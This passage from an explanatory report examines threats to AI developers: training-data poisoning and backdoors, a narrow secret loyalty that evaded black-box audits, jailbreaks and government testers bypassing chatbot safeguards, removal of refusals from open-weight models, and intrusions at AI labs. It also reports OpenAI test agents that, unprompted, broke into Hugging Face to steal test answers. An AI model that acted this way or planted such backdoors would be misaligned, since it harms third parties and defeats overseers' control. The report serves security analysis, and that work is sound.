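Hu and colleagues also used about 500,000 poisoned documents (0.1% of the data), 2,000 times as many as the 250 that produced gibberish. They tried smaller amounts only in the largest model and only with the odd string. With 50,000 documents the agent issued the command on 0.8% of requests, and with 2,500 it did so on 1.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference between them is probably noise. Making a model take a harmful action seems to require far more poisoned documents than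 making it produce gibberish, at least if the backdoor has to work often.

Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable because success rose with model size throughout their tests, but this is a long extrapolation from 4 billion parameters. All three models also trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether 500,000 documents would still be enough in a training set hundreds of times larger.

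In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues found nearly the opposite trend for a different kind of poison, with post-training removing more of its effect from the largest model than from the smallest. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included short comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Post-training reduced this gap to 2.6 points, but in the smallest model it reduced the gap only from 18.6 points to 7.4.

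Both results can be right. A preference with no trigger can affect any answer, so many examples in ordinary post-training can change it. But a backdoor's trigger never appears in clean examples, so post-training does not teach the model to ignore it. Neither study tested this explanation, but if it is correct, outsiders will find it harder to spread propaganda through a model's training than to plant a rare and specific fault.

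### Getting planted text into the training data

An outsider cannot control which sites developers copy, how they extract the text or what they discard. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds that comments posted on other people's web pages would end up in training data. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and put simulated comments through the process that built an open training collection.

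Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of those then survived the filters for language and quality:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the collection would therefore have to try about 190,000 random pages. Most would have no place to comment, so the attacker would post about 6,500 comments, which is feasible with automated tools. Matching the 500,000 documents in the agent experiment would take about 13 million comments.

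Even the smaller figure overstates what an attacker could achieve. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, while the gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens, more than 30 times as much text. Many sites also block automated posting in ways that Graf and colleagues could not detect from archived pages. However, their estimate covers only one set of filters, and an attacker who knew a developer's filters could write text to suit them. That risk is greater for open projects, which publish their filters and sources, than for companies that keep both secret.

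A few large image collections are lists of web addresses, so whoever owns an address controls what developers download from it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that someone could have poisoned 0.01% of one such collection for about $60 by buying lapsed addresses.

People opposed to AI are already trying to poison models. Poison Fountain, a project launched around the start of 2026, serves plausible but faulty text and code to the programs that collect training data. Futurism reported a source's claim that the project's members work for major American AI companies. If so, they may have chosen a method open to any outsider because it is much safer than tampering with their employers' data.

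Zhang and colleagues measured how far the output of such tools had spread. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sources, all run by the tools' own developers. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, and most of the rest came from Nepenthes, a tool meant mainly to waste the time of data-collecting programs. A search of more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a published training collection, found one Nepenthes page. The campaign has so far achieved very little, at least on the web. Nobody trained a model on any of this material to test its effect.

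Even an outsider who gets text into the training data has to wait months for the next model, cannot test the result before release, and may never learn whether a later training stage erased it. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray". It is better suited to causing trouble for the industry in general than to carrying out an attack on a specific date.

### The DeepSeek R1 case

Banerjee and Aarne write that one person has already planted a backdoor in a major model. They say that a jailbreaker (someone who writes prompts that get round a model's safeguards) known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it.

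The original source is a blog post, *Poison in the Pipeline* by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025). It reports that R1, apparently without an internet connection, dropped its restraints when given a short prompt that named Pliny and asked it to "liberate" itself. Pliny had earlier published a collection of jailbreaks for more than 25 models, and Figueroa and Pliny inferred that R1 had learned the behaviour from that collection.

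The collection was public, so R1 may well have trained on it. But the post gives no evidence from DeepSeek's training data and no confirmation from the company. It also reports no comparison with similar prompts that named someone else, so the prompt might have worked only because R1 was easy to jailbreak.

The Stack reported a similar episode in which Pliny jailbroke another Chinese model, Qwen 2.5-Max, by having its search tool fetch text he had put online months before. A security researcher at Cato Networks classed this as indirect prompt injection, in which a model picks up instructions from material it reads while answering. This can work even if the training data isn't poisoned. The R1 case is therefore a plausible example of public text weakening a model's safeguards, but it is poor evidence that a lone outsider can plant a backdoor on purpose.

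### Why a loyalty is harder to plant than a trigger

A simple backdoor is a single association that the attacker can repeat in every poisoned document, whereas a loyalty has to work in situations the attacker never wrote about. The model must recognise when an action would help its secret beneficiary, choose something useful to do, and avoid revealing its loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that scattered web documents could shape behaviour so precisely. They also thought the models of early 2026 lacked the ability to scheme for someone else, but note that the same poisoned data could have a more serious effect in a more capable model.

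Researchers have built a model with a limited secret loyalty, using the access an insider would have. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes how they fine-tuned it to favour one politician. When a user showed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. With everyone else it behaved as a normal assistant. Black-box audits, in which testers can question a model but cannot examine its weights, did not detect the loyalty.

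This loyalty is closer to a backdoor with a broad trigger than to an AI that plans on someone's behalf. The experiment shows that a person who controls fine-tuning can hide a dangerous political bias from outside testers, but not that he could make an AGI serve him reliably through years of further training and changing tasks.

### Defences and their limits

Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first, and the developer can then examine both the data and the finished model. That advantage depends on the developer being able to recognise poisoned text or its effects on the model.

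Most filters check the form of a text rather than whether it is correct. Zhang and colleagues had people check a sample of Poison Fountain's code, and 66.5% of the sample contained errors such as broken logic. Yet 93.6% of the code passed a standard set of filters, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from public repositories. Only between 0.1% and 50.8% of its prose passed, but the filters removed the rest because of its format, not its mistakes. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims.

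A better filter would still make an attack harder. If it caught 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needed 250 to survive would have to plant 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation and conclude that even this accuracy is inadequate, since the poison would remain a tiny part of a frontier model's data. That is a fair worry if the attacker is a state, but a thousandfold increase in work could well stop a hobbyist. The filter must also spare good text, because wrongly rejecting 1% of a 100-trillion-token collection would discard a trillion tokens.

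Careful insiders can defeat filters in other ways. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment on post-training data in which an AI judge failed to pick out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked. In another experiment, a model acquired a backdoor although neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appeared in its training data.

Data records show where each item came from, when the developer collected it, and what was done to it afterwards. They help investigators trace a backdoor after it is found, but they can't reveal that a model has one. A full history, with the weights saved at every step of training, would need an impractical amount of storage. Training is hard to repeat exactly, so an auditor who reran it and got a slightly different model could not tell whether anyone had tampered with the original.

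Auditors of the model itself either question it or examine its internal workings. Questioning takes little effort but is unlikely to hit on a well-chosen trigger. Examining the weights can reveal backdoors that questioning misses, but it requires access that outside auditors seldom have, and interpreting the findings from a frontier model takes a lot of time and resources.

Developers can also cryptographically sign checkpoints, the saved copies of a model's weights. The signature lets anyone confirm that the model in use is the one the developer approved, which protects against someone replacing the model with another. It does not protect against poisoned data, because a model that learned a backdoor during normal training would still receive a valid signature. The weights also change constantly during training, so there is no fixed copy to check them against.

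Since none of these measures can guarantee a clean model, Hu and colleagues favour monitoring what an agent does. Whatever the trigger, their agent still had to issue a command, and an isolated environment or a rule requiring human approval could have stopped the command. This approach works less well when the harmful output looks like ordinary work, such as a subtle flaw in a long piece of code.

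### What each attacker could achieve

A lone hobbyist could easily write 250 documents and might get some of them into a model's training data. Most likely this would have no effect. The next most likely result is a minor oddity, such as a phrase that makes one model produce nonsense. Hobbyists could plant a much better backdoor in an open-weight model on their own computers, where they have complete control over it, but they would then have to persuade other people to use the altered copy.

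A terrorist group with some money could post on a larger scale and might hope to make models more sympathetic to its cause. The company-preference experiment suggests that post-training would remove most of the effect. The group would have a better chance in a language with little text online, where the same number of posts makes up more of the training data. An agent that ran the group's commands would be much more valuable, but on present evidence, creating one could take hundreds of thousands of surviving documents. The group would also need to find a victim who used the right model without anyone watching what the model did. No experiment so far suggests that an outside group could use poisoning to gain control of a frontier model.

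An insider with access to post-training data avoids most of these obstacles. He can learn what the filters look for, place his examples where the model will certainly train on them, test the result and try again. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that a modest number of examples would be enough to create a backdoor, and that he could also give the model a narrow loyalty. He would still have to get past colleagues who check the data, retrain the model or examine its weights. At a company close to AGI, one employee who managed this could do more damage than a large number of people posting on the web.

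## Experiments on how much AI helps an attacker

Most attackers have no reason to steal or corrupt a model if a model they can already use will help them. Researchers measure that help with three kinds of experiment. Compliance tests check whether a model answers harmful requests. Uplift trials compare how well people do a task with and without AI. In autonomous tests, researchers give an AI a practice target and record how far it gets by itself.

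### Whether models answer harmful requests

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested the four most widely used AI platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two platforms to planning a mass-casualty bombing and the other two to planning an attack on the electricity grid. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released that November, all four produced feasible plans, each in under 12 hours. Every platform at some point refused, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got around these measures each time with common techniques. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, who also advised on which parts they could safely verify.

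This is good evidence that the safeguards on leading commercial models will not reliably stop a determined user. The results are little help in comparing companies' safeguards, because GAO ran only one scenario on each platform and did not name the platforms. The investigators also had an advantage over real plotters, because they risked nothing worse than a suspended account, whereas a terrorist who keeps triggering refusals may attract the attention of the company and possibly the police.

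Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, has tested many more models but asked each question only once, in English, with no follow-up. In a pilot published in July 2026, it put almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist activity to 27 models, or about 90 per model. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that around a third of the answers (32%, according to DW) gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find.

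The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they began by refusing and then supplied the content. If all the usable help came from the 43% of answers that were not full refusals, about three-quarters of those answers were usable. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about some other weapons. Changing only the stated purpose of a request raised compliance from 17% to 42%, which suggests that many safeguards depend more on how a request is framed than on what the answer would let someone do.

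Tech Against Terrorism calls these figures a conservative floor, because a real user would ask again after a refusal and because the pilot covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse it had identified. That is a fair description of how often the models complied, but the pilot relied on someone's judgement of whether each answer was usable, and nobody tested this by trying to use one.

In October, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported on a larger run by the same organisation, with hundreds of requests to more than 130 models. Three in five failed. A model failed if it gave a single complete and specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100. The first condition is so strict that a model that gave such an answer to one in 200 requests, on average, would have a 63% chance of failing a test of 200 requests. A strict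 rule makes sense for the deadliest weapons, where one answer might be all an attacker needs, but the failure rate does not show how often models help.

Earlier tests produced a much higher compliance rate. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers simulated users planning shootings, assassinations and bombings in November and December 2025, and the chatbots gave "actionable assistance" about 75% of the time. In one case, ChatGPT offered campus maps to a user who had asked about school violence. These tests differed from Tech Against Terrorism's pilot in the chatbots tested, the requests made and the definition of help.

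### Why compliance is not uplift

A campus map is a troubling thing to give such a user, but he could have found one on the university's website. AI safety researchers use "uplift" to mean an increase in human capability that results from access to AI, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains. For an attacker with a particular aim, it can be written as a difference:

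uplift = probability of success with AI − probability of success with the next best tools

A compliance test estimates neither probability, because a model may comply and give a wrong answer, a correct one that the user already had, or one that the user lacks the skill or materials to act on. GAO acknowledges that the information in its four plans was not new. The platforms added speed, assembling the plans in hours rather than weeks or months. Speed can help an attacker, because a plotter who needs months may lose interest or get caught. But to measure the time saved, GAO would have needed a second team to plan the same attacks without AI.

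A model can also pass a compliance test, which checks whether it refuses harmful requests, and still help an attacker. Someone learning to keep cells alive in a laboratory asks much the same questions whether they want to cure a disease or cause one, so a model that refuses every openly violent request will still answer those questions.

How much AI helps an attacker depends on which step it helps with. Suppose a plotter working alone has a 50% chance of making a sound plan and, if he does, a 5% chance of carrying it out, for an overall chance of 2.5%. An AI that raised his chance of making a sound plan to 90% would raise his overall chance to 4.5%, nearly double, but he would still very likely fail. An AI that instead raised his chance of carrying out the plan to 50% would raise his overall chance to 25%. Compliance tests mostly concern information and planning, so they can't show whether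 AI helps with execution, where people have usually failed.

### Trials with novices

Governments and companies increasingly rely on uplift trials to decide how to govern and release models, according to Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026). Early trials found little benefit from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, cites an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over the internet in planning biological threats, and the difference was not statistically significant. It also cites a RAND exercise that found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI. Both studies tested planning on paper, using models now several generations old.

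By early 2025, AI models were much better at biology. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial to address this question. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The AI group could choose among the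 latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Forecast for the three core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
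| Succeeded at growing cells, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main measure, the groups differed by one person. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey that collected forecasts before the results were known. The respondents were 30 people with a record of accurate forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. They expected AI to more than double the completion rate, and they overestimated how well both groups in the experiment would do.

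The trial found no significant difference, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

Hong and colleagues looked for smaller effects in two other ways. They combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI therefore probably helped, though it may have slightly reduced success, and it very probably did not triple the success rate. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that a larger share of the AI group than of the group without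 AI reached 21 of them. Participants with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. AI seems to have helped novices start the tasks and get further in them, but it did not seem to help many more of them finish.

Based on the chat records, this may be because the models often made mistakes that a novice could not recognise when a task required them to analyse genetic sequences and choose materials. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but people who used them more did not do better at that task. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because practical skills are easier to learn by watching someone. During the trial, the AI group became less confident that AI was helping, while the internet group became more confident that AI would have helped them.

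These results support the view that tacit knowledge is a real barrier in biology, but a lower one than the history of Aum Shinrikyo suggests. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which specialists had expected to be hard without a teacher, and five completed the core tasks. However, someone working in secret would also have to equip a laboratory, obtain materials and combine the tasks into one continuous project, none of which the participants had to do.

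The models helped much more when the work was done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight collections. Some problems took up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 with scientific and programming experience worked either only with it or only without it. Participants were about four times as accurate with AI as with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9).

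On three of the four collections with expert results, the novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. The comparison favors the novices because the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Participants also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. Even so, an effect this large is hard to dismiss. Both trials used models from around mid-2025, so their results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the models. A computer task requires only a correct written answer, while a laboratory task also requires carrying out the physical work.

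A smaller trial from November 2026 used newer models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company asked 20 novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a weapon. Ten used an early version of Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, so two people earned all of the Kimi group's points, an average of 33 each.

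The trial measures whether releasing Beam would add to the help that people could already get from Kimi K3. It does not measure uplift over web search, because both groups used AI. The many scores of zero are mildly reassuring about what novices can do with recent models, but two participants scored high, which is a reason not to rely on averages. Only a few people in any population will try to make a weapon, and they may resemble those two more than the typical participant. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

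The evidence from physical laboratories is more than a year out of date. When Hong and colleagues' experiment (the Active Site trial) began, the best available model could not do much of what current models do routinely, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Novices are also getting more practice. The trial's participants had four hours of training in using AI, whereas *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that former members of Boko Haram said they had begun using it years ago.

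Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that uplift depends on what the user already knows, and that experts may use AI to move into a neighbouring field. A trained chemist who turns to biology can already work in a laboratory and is more likely than a novice to notice a bad answer. Past biological attacks by insiders suggest that such a person would also be more dangerous than a beginner. An experiment that finds little uplift for undergraduates therefore does not rule out a large uplift for the chemist.

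### AI acting alone

In the computer-based biology trial, novices using the models often did worse than the models alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues conclude that the participants were not using the models as effectively as they could have. An attacker avoids this problem if an AI can do the whole job, which is increasingly possible in hacking because it requires no physical work.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Some of its tests use simulated company networks, which models can attack without harming anyone. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended network. Less than eight months later, two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest one.

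The institute published those results in December 2026 as *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in, and the models did original security research to break through. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

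The conditions were easier than those a real attacker would face. The models ran with their safeguards off, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help. Nobody defended the network during the attack, whereas a company's security staff might have noticed the intruder and shut it out. A mistake in the setup also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The results show that the models can defeat hardened systems, but not how often they would succeed against a company that was monitoring its network.

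Still, the $1,000 budget of an amateur, RAND's lowest grade of attacker, would pay for five runs at $168 each. An amateur using one of these models without safeguards would have technical skills that RAND expected only of professional teams. The amateur would still need to choose a worthwhile target, get into its network and avoid the people defending it.

The institute's test involved no human participants, so it did not measure uplift directly. But an unskilled attacker would have almost no chance of taking over a hardened network alone, so nearly all of the model's success would be uplift for him. A professional team would gain less, because it might have got in anyway and would mainly save time and money.

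Biology has no equivalent yet, because someone still has to do the physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* lists automated laboratories operated by AI among the causes for concern. If such laboratories became common and accepted orders from strangers, the results of trials with inexperienced undergraduates would be much less relevant.

### Safeguards and restricted release

To stop customers from misusing a model, developers train it to refuse harmful requests and run separate filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. They also watch accounts for signs of abuse and may ask for proof of identity before allowing sensitive work. A user who gets past one of these measures may still face another.

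None of the safeguards on AI models is reliable. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, among others, has found that nobody can fully secure an AI system. In the computer-based biology trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards. Developers have improved their safeguards since then, but GAO's investigators still bypassed the safeguards on all four platforms in 2026.

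Safeguards can be worth having even if determined people get past them. They slow an attacker down, may expose him, and stop people who would give up after a few refusals. But the people they stop are mostly impulsive. A patient, organised attacker is more likely both to get past them and to succeed afterwards, so safeguards probably reduce the number of attempts more than they reduce the danger.

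Anthropic also limits who can use its most capable models. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool. It has since offered two versions of its best model. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology and is generally available. Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

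Refusals can block security researchers and vaccine developers, who need answers that would be dangerous in other hands, because a conversation is not reliable evidence of who is asking. Checking the organisation is more dependable than judging the wording of a request, but the safeguard then depends on the organisation's own security. Anthropic found this when a Discord group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment. Checking organisations also does little against an insider at an approved company.

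On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The pause suggests that Anthropic does not consider its present filters good enough for its next models. It does not withdraw models already on sale or bind Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks earlier.

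A pause by one company therefore protects the public only while its unreleased models can do dangerous things that nobody else's can. That period may be short but still valuable if software companies use it to fix flaws.

### Altered open-weight models

All of these measures work only if the developer controls the computers that run the model. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, the only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. They can remove that training with freely available tools or download a copy from which someone else has removed it.

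Tech Against Terrorism included two such copies in its pilot, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Anadolu Agency's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi* reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 on the October test before someone removed its refusals and about 3 afterwards. (Anadolu applies the three-in-five failure rate only to models with their refusals removed, but CBS News, to which Tech Against Terrorism gave the research, applies it to the whole test.) An open-weight model's score on a compliance test is therefore a poor predictor of how it will behave for someone who wants to misuse it.

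A model that never refuses may still provide little uplift if, like Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, it knows far less than a frontier model. For now, models without safeguards are mostly less capable than those with them, but this will not last if open-weight models keep trailing the frontier by six months to a year. At that pace, anyone with suitable hardware could have a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra sometime between May and November 2027. The institute tested Astra with its safeguards off, which is how an altered open-weight model normally runs.

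A developer's last real opportunity to prevent misuse is before release. One approach, used in Reflection's trial of Beam, is to test whether a new model would help an attacker more than the models he can already get. This comparison makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally helpful one is freely available. It works less well as a rule for a whole industry. If each new model raised a novice's chance of success by 20% over the last, every developer could call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the chance would be about six times as high.

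Tech Against Terrorism asks developers to test models for terrorist misuse before release and governments to track the distribution of models without safeguards, but it does not want a ban on open-weight models. Websites that host models without safeguards could also remove them, which would make them harder for casual users to find but would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

Once a capable model is circulating without safeguards, protection depends on obstacles outside the model, such as the difficulty of getting materials and setting up a laboratory in biology, or security staff who notice an intruder in hacking. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and no one defended the UK AI Security Institute's network, so neither experiment tested these obstacles.

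## Recorded intrusions, leaks and physical attacks against AI developers

Outsiders with no apparent government backing have got into OpenAI's or Anthropic's systems at least three times since 2023, reaching staff discussions, a restricted model and a code repository. None is reported to have copied a model's weights. But one group stopped on purpose and another seems to have wanted only to use the model, so these cases are weak evidence that the weights were well protected.

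### OpenAI's internal forum, 2023

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI. This account comes from a New York Times investigation based on two people familiar with the incident, which The Star carried as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

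OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), the company made this decision because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to be an individual without government ties. The public found out 15 months later from a newspaper report. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical programme manager at OpenAI, worried that a state such as China could have broken in just as easily.

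It is unclear how OpenAI noticed the hacker, or how sure it could be that nobody had sponsored the theft. The forum discussions contained design know-how worth more to a rival company or a government than to a terrorist group, so a hacker working alone would have gained most by selling them.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

The Discord group that reached Mythos got in on the day Anthropic announced the model. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the group could guess where Mythos was by combining one member's access with leaked information. The member worked for an Anthropic contractor and could already enter some of the systems that Anthropic's suppliers use. The leaked information, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up involved in AI training, showed how Anthropic had handled earlier models.

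The group's members used the model continuously and still had access when Bloomberg reported on them later that month. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was "investigating a report", which suggests that it learned of the intrusion from journalists rather than from its own monitoring. Harmless requests from a contractor's environment would have looked much like ordinary use. Details of the model had already leaked before the announcement, when Fortune found them in a publicly accessible database where Anthropic had left them.

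The Mercor breach shows why attackers' chances of success should not be treated as independent. One group's theft made another group's intrusion easier, and would have helped anyone else who read the leaked material. Anthropic could not have prevented this by improving security in its own offices, because the information came from a supplier.

David Lindner of Contrast Security thought a leak was bound to happen, since thousands of people across the 40 or so approved companies probably had access to Mythos. The more people have access, the more likely it is that at least one will let an outsider in, and Anthropic could not run the programme without trusting many people it had not hired.

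### Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI

In mid-September 2026, Hacktron, a small security firm, published an account of how it had broken into OpenAI. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that three researchers in India did the work. They went from studying a flaw in image-processing software to reaching an internal OpenAI code repository in less than 72 hours.

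*Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) describes how the researchers first took over the server that ran OpenAI's public support forum. A second flaw, in the system that lets people use one account for several services, then gave them access to the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in to the forum. One was an OpenAI employee whose account on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was connected to the company's internal code. The researchers used that account to propose a harmless change to the code, which proved they had access, and deliberately avoided looking at anything sensitive.

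Hacktron told OpenAI about the break-in, and OpenAI fixed its flaw about 14 hours later and paid the researchers $6,500. A hostile group with the same access could have read the code for information about other systems, or hidden a weakness inside a useful-looking change, though companies normally review proposed changes before accepting them. Access to a code repository does not by itself give access to the model weights.

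Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found the image-processing flaw for the three researchers, but they could not build a reliable attack on it. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, they used it to build a working attack overnight. This is unusually direct evidence of uplift, because the same people attacked the same flaw with an older and a newer model. But it is only one case, and the researchers may also have learned from their failures with the older model.

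Three people working for three days is far less than the ten professionals and several months that RAND assumes for a leading criminal group. The three days somewhat understate the attackers' effort, since they had started looking for flaws at frontier AI companies a few months earlier. Even so, an AI company should not assume that only a large gang could get this far.

### The accidental attack on Hugging Face

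In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing without safeguards broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to their test. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that nobody had told the agents to do this. No malicious person was involved, but a malicious group with similar agents would face the same defences, which had mixed results. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026). *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face's defences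 worked better, as its AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion and AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no sign that the intruders had altered the models it offers to the public. However, the commercial models it first tried refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker, so it had to use a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers.

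### Insiders and leaked weights

US courts have convicted at least one insider from a leading AI developer. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied confidential files while secretly working with technology companies in China. The files covered the design of Google's AI chips and data centres and the software that runs them, but did not include a model. Google investigated after learning that he had appeared at a conference in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit, so Ding only partly counts as a non-state actor.

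The OpenAI engineer accused in October 2026 of hiding a recording device was, if the allegation is true, after conversations and not files.

Neither man is accused of stealing a frontier model's weights, but weights have leaked in other ways. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA models with approved researchers, someone posted the weights publicly online. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. Neither model was the most capable of its day, and Meta soon published better ones deliberately, so the leaks probably did little lasting harm.

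In both cases the developer had already given the weights to people outside the company. Together with the Mythos intrusion, these cases suggest that attackers may find it easier to go through a developer's partners and customers than to break into its own servers. A developer that never hands over its weights can't have them stolen that way, but its contractors can still expose access to the model.

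### Attacks on people

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It landed on a metal gate and started a small fire, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Nobody was hurt. About an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

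*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (US Department of Justice, 2026) reports that officers found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document entitled "Your Last Warning". The document called for killing AI executives and investors, listed names and addresses, and asked others to join in. The defendant had emailed a version to his former college the same day. Prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. They said they would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he had meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

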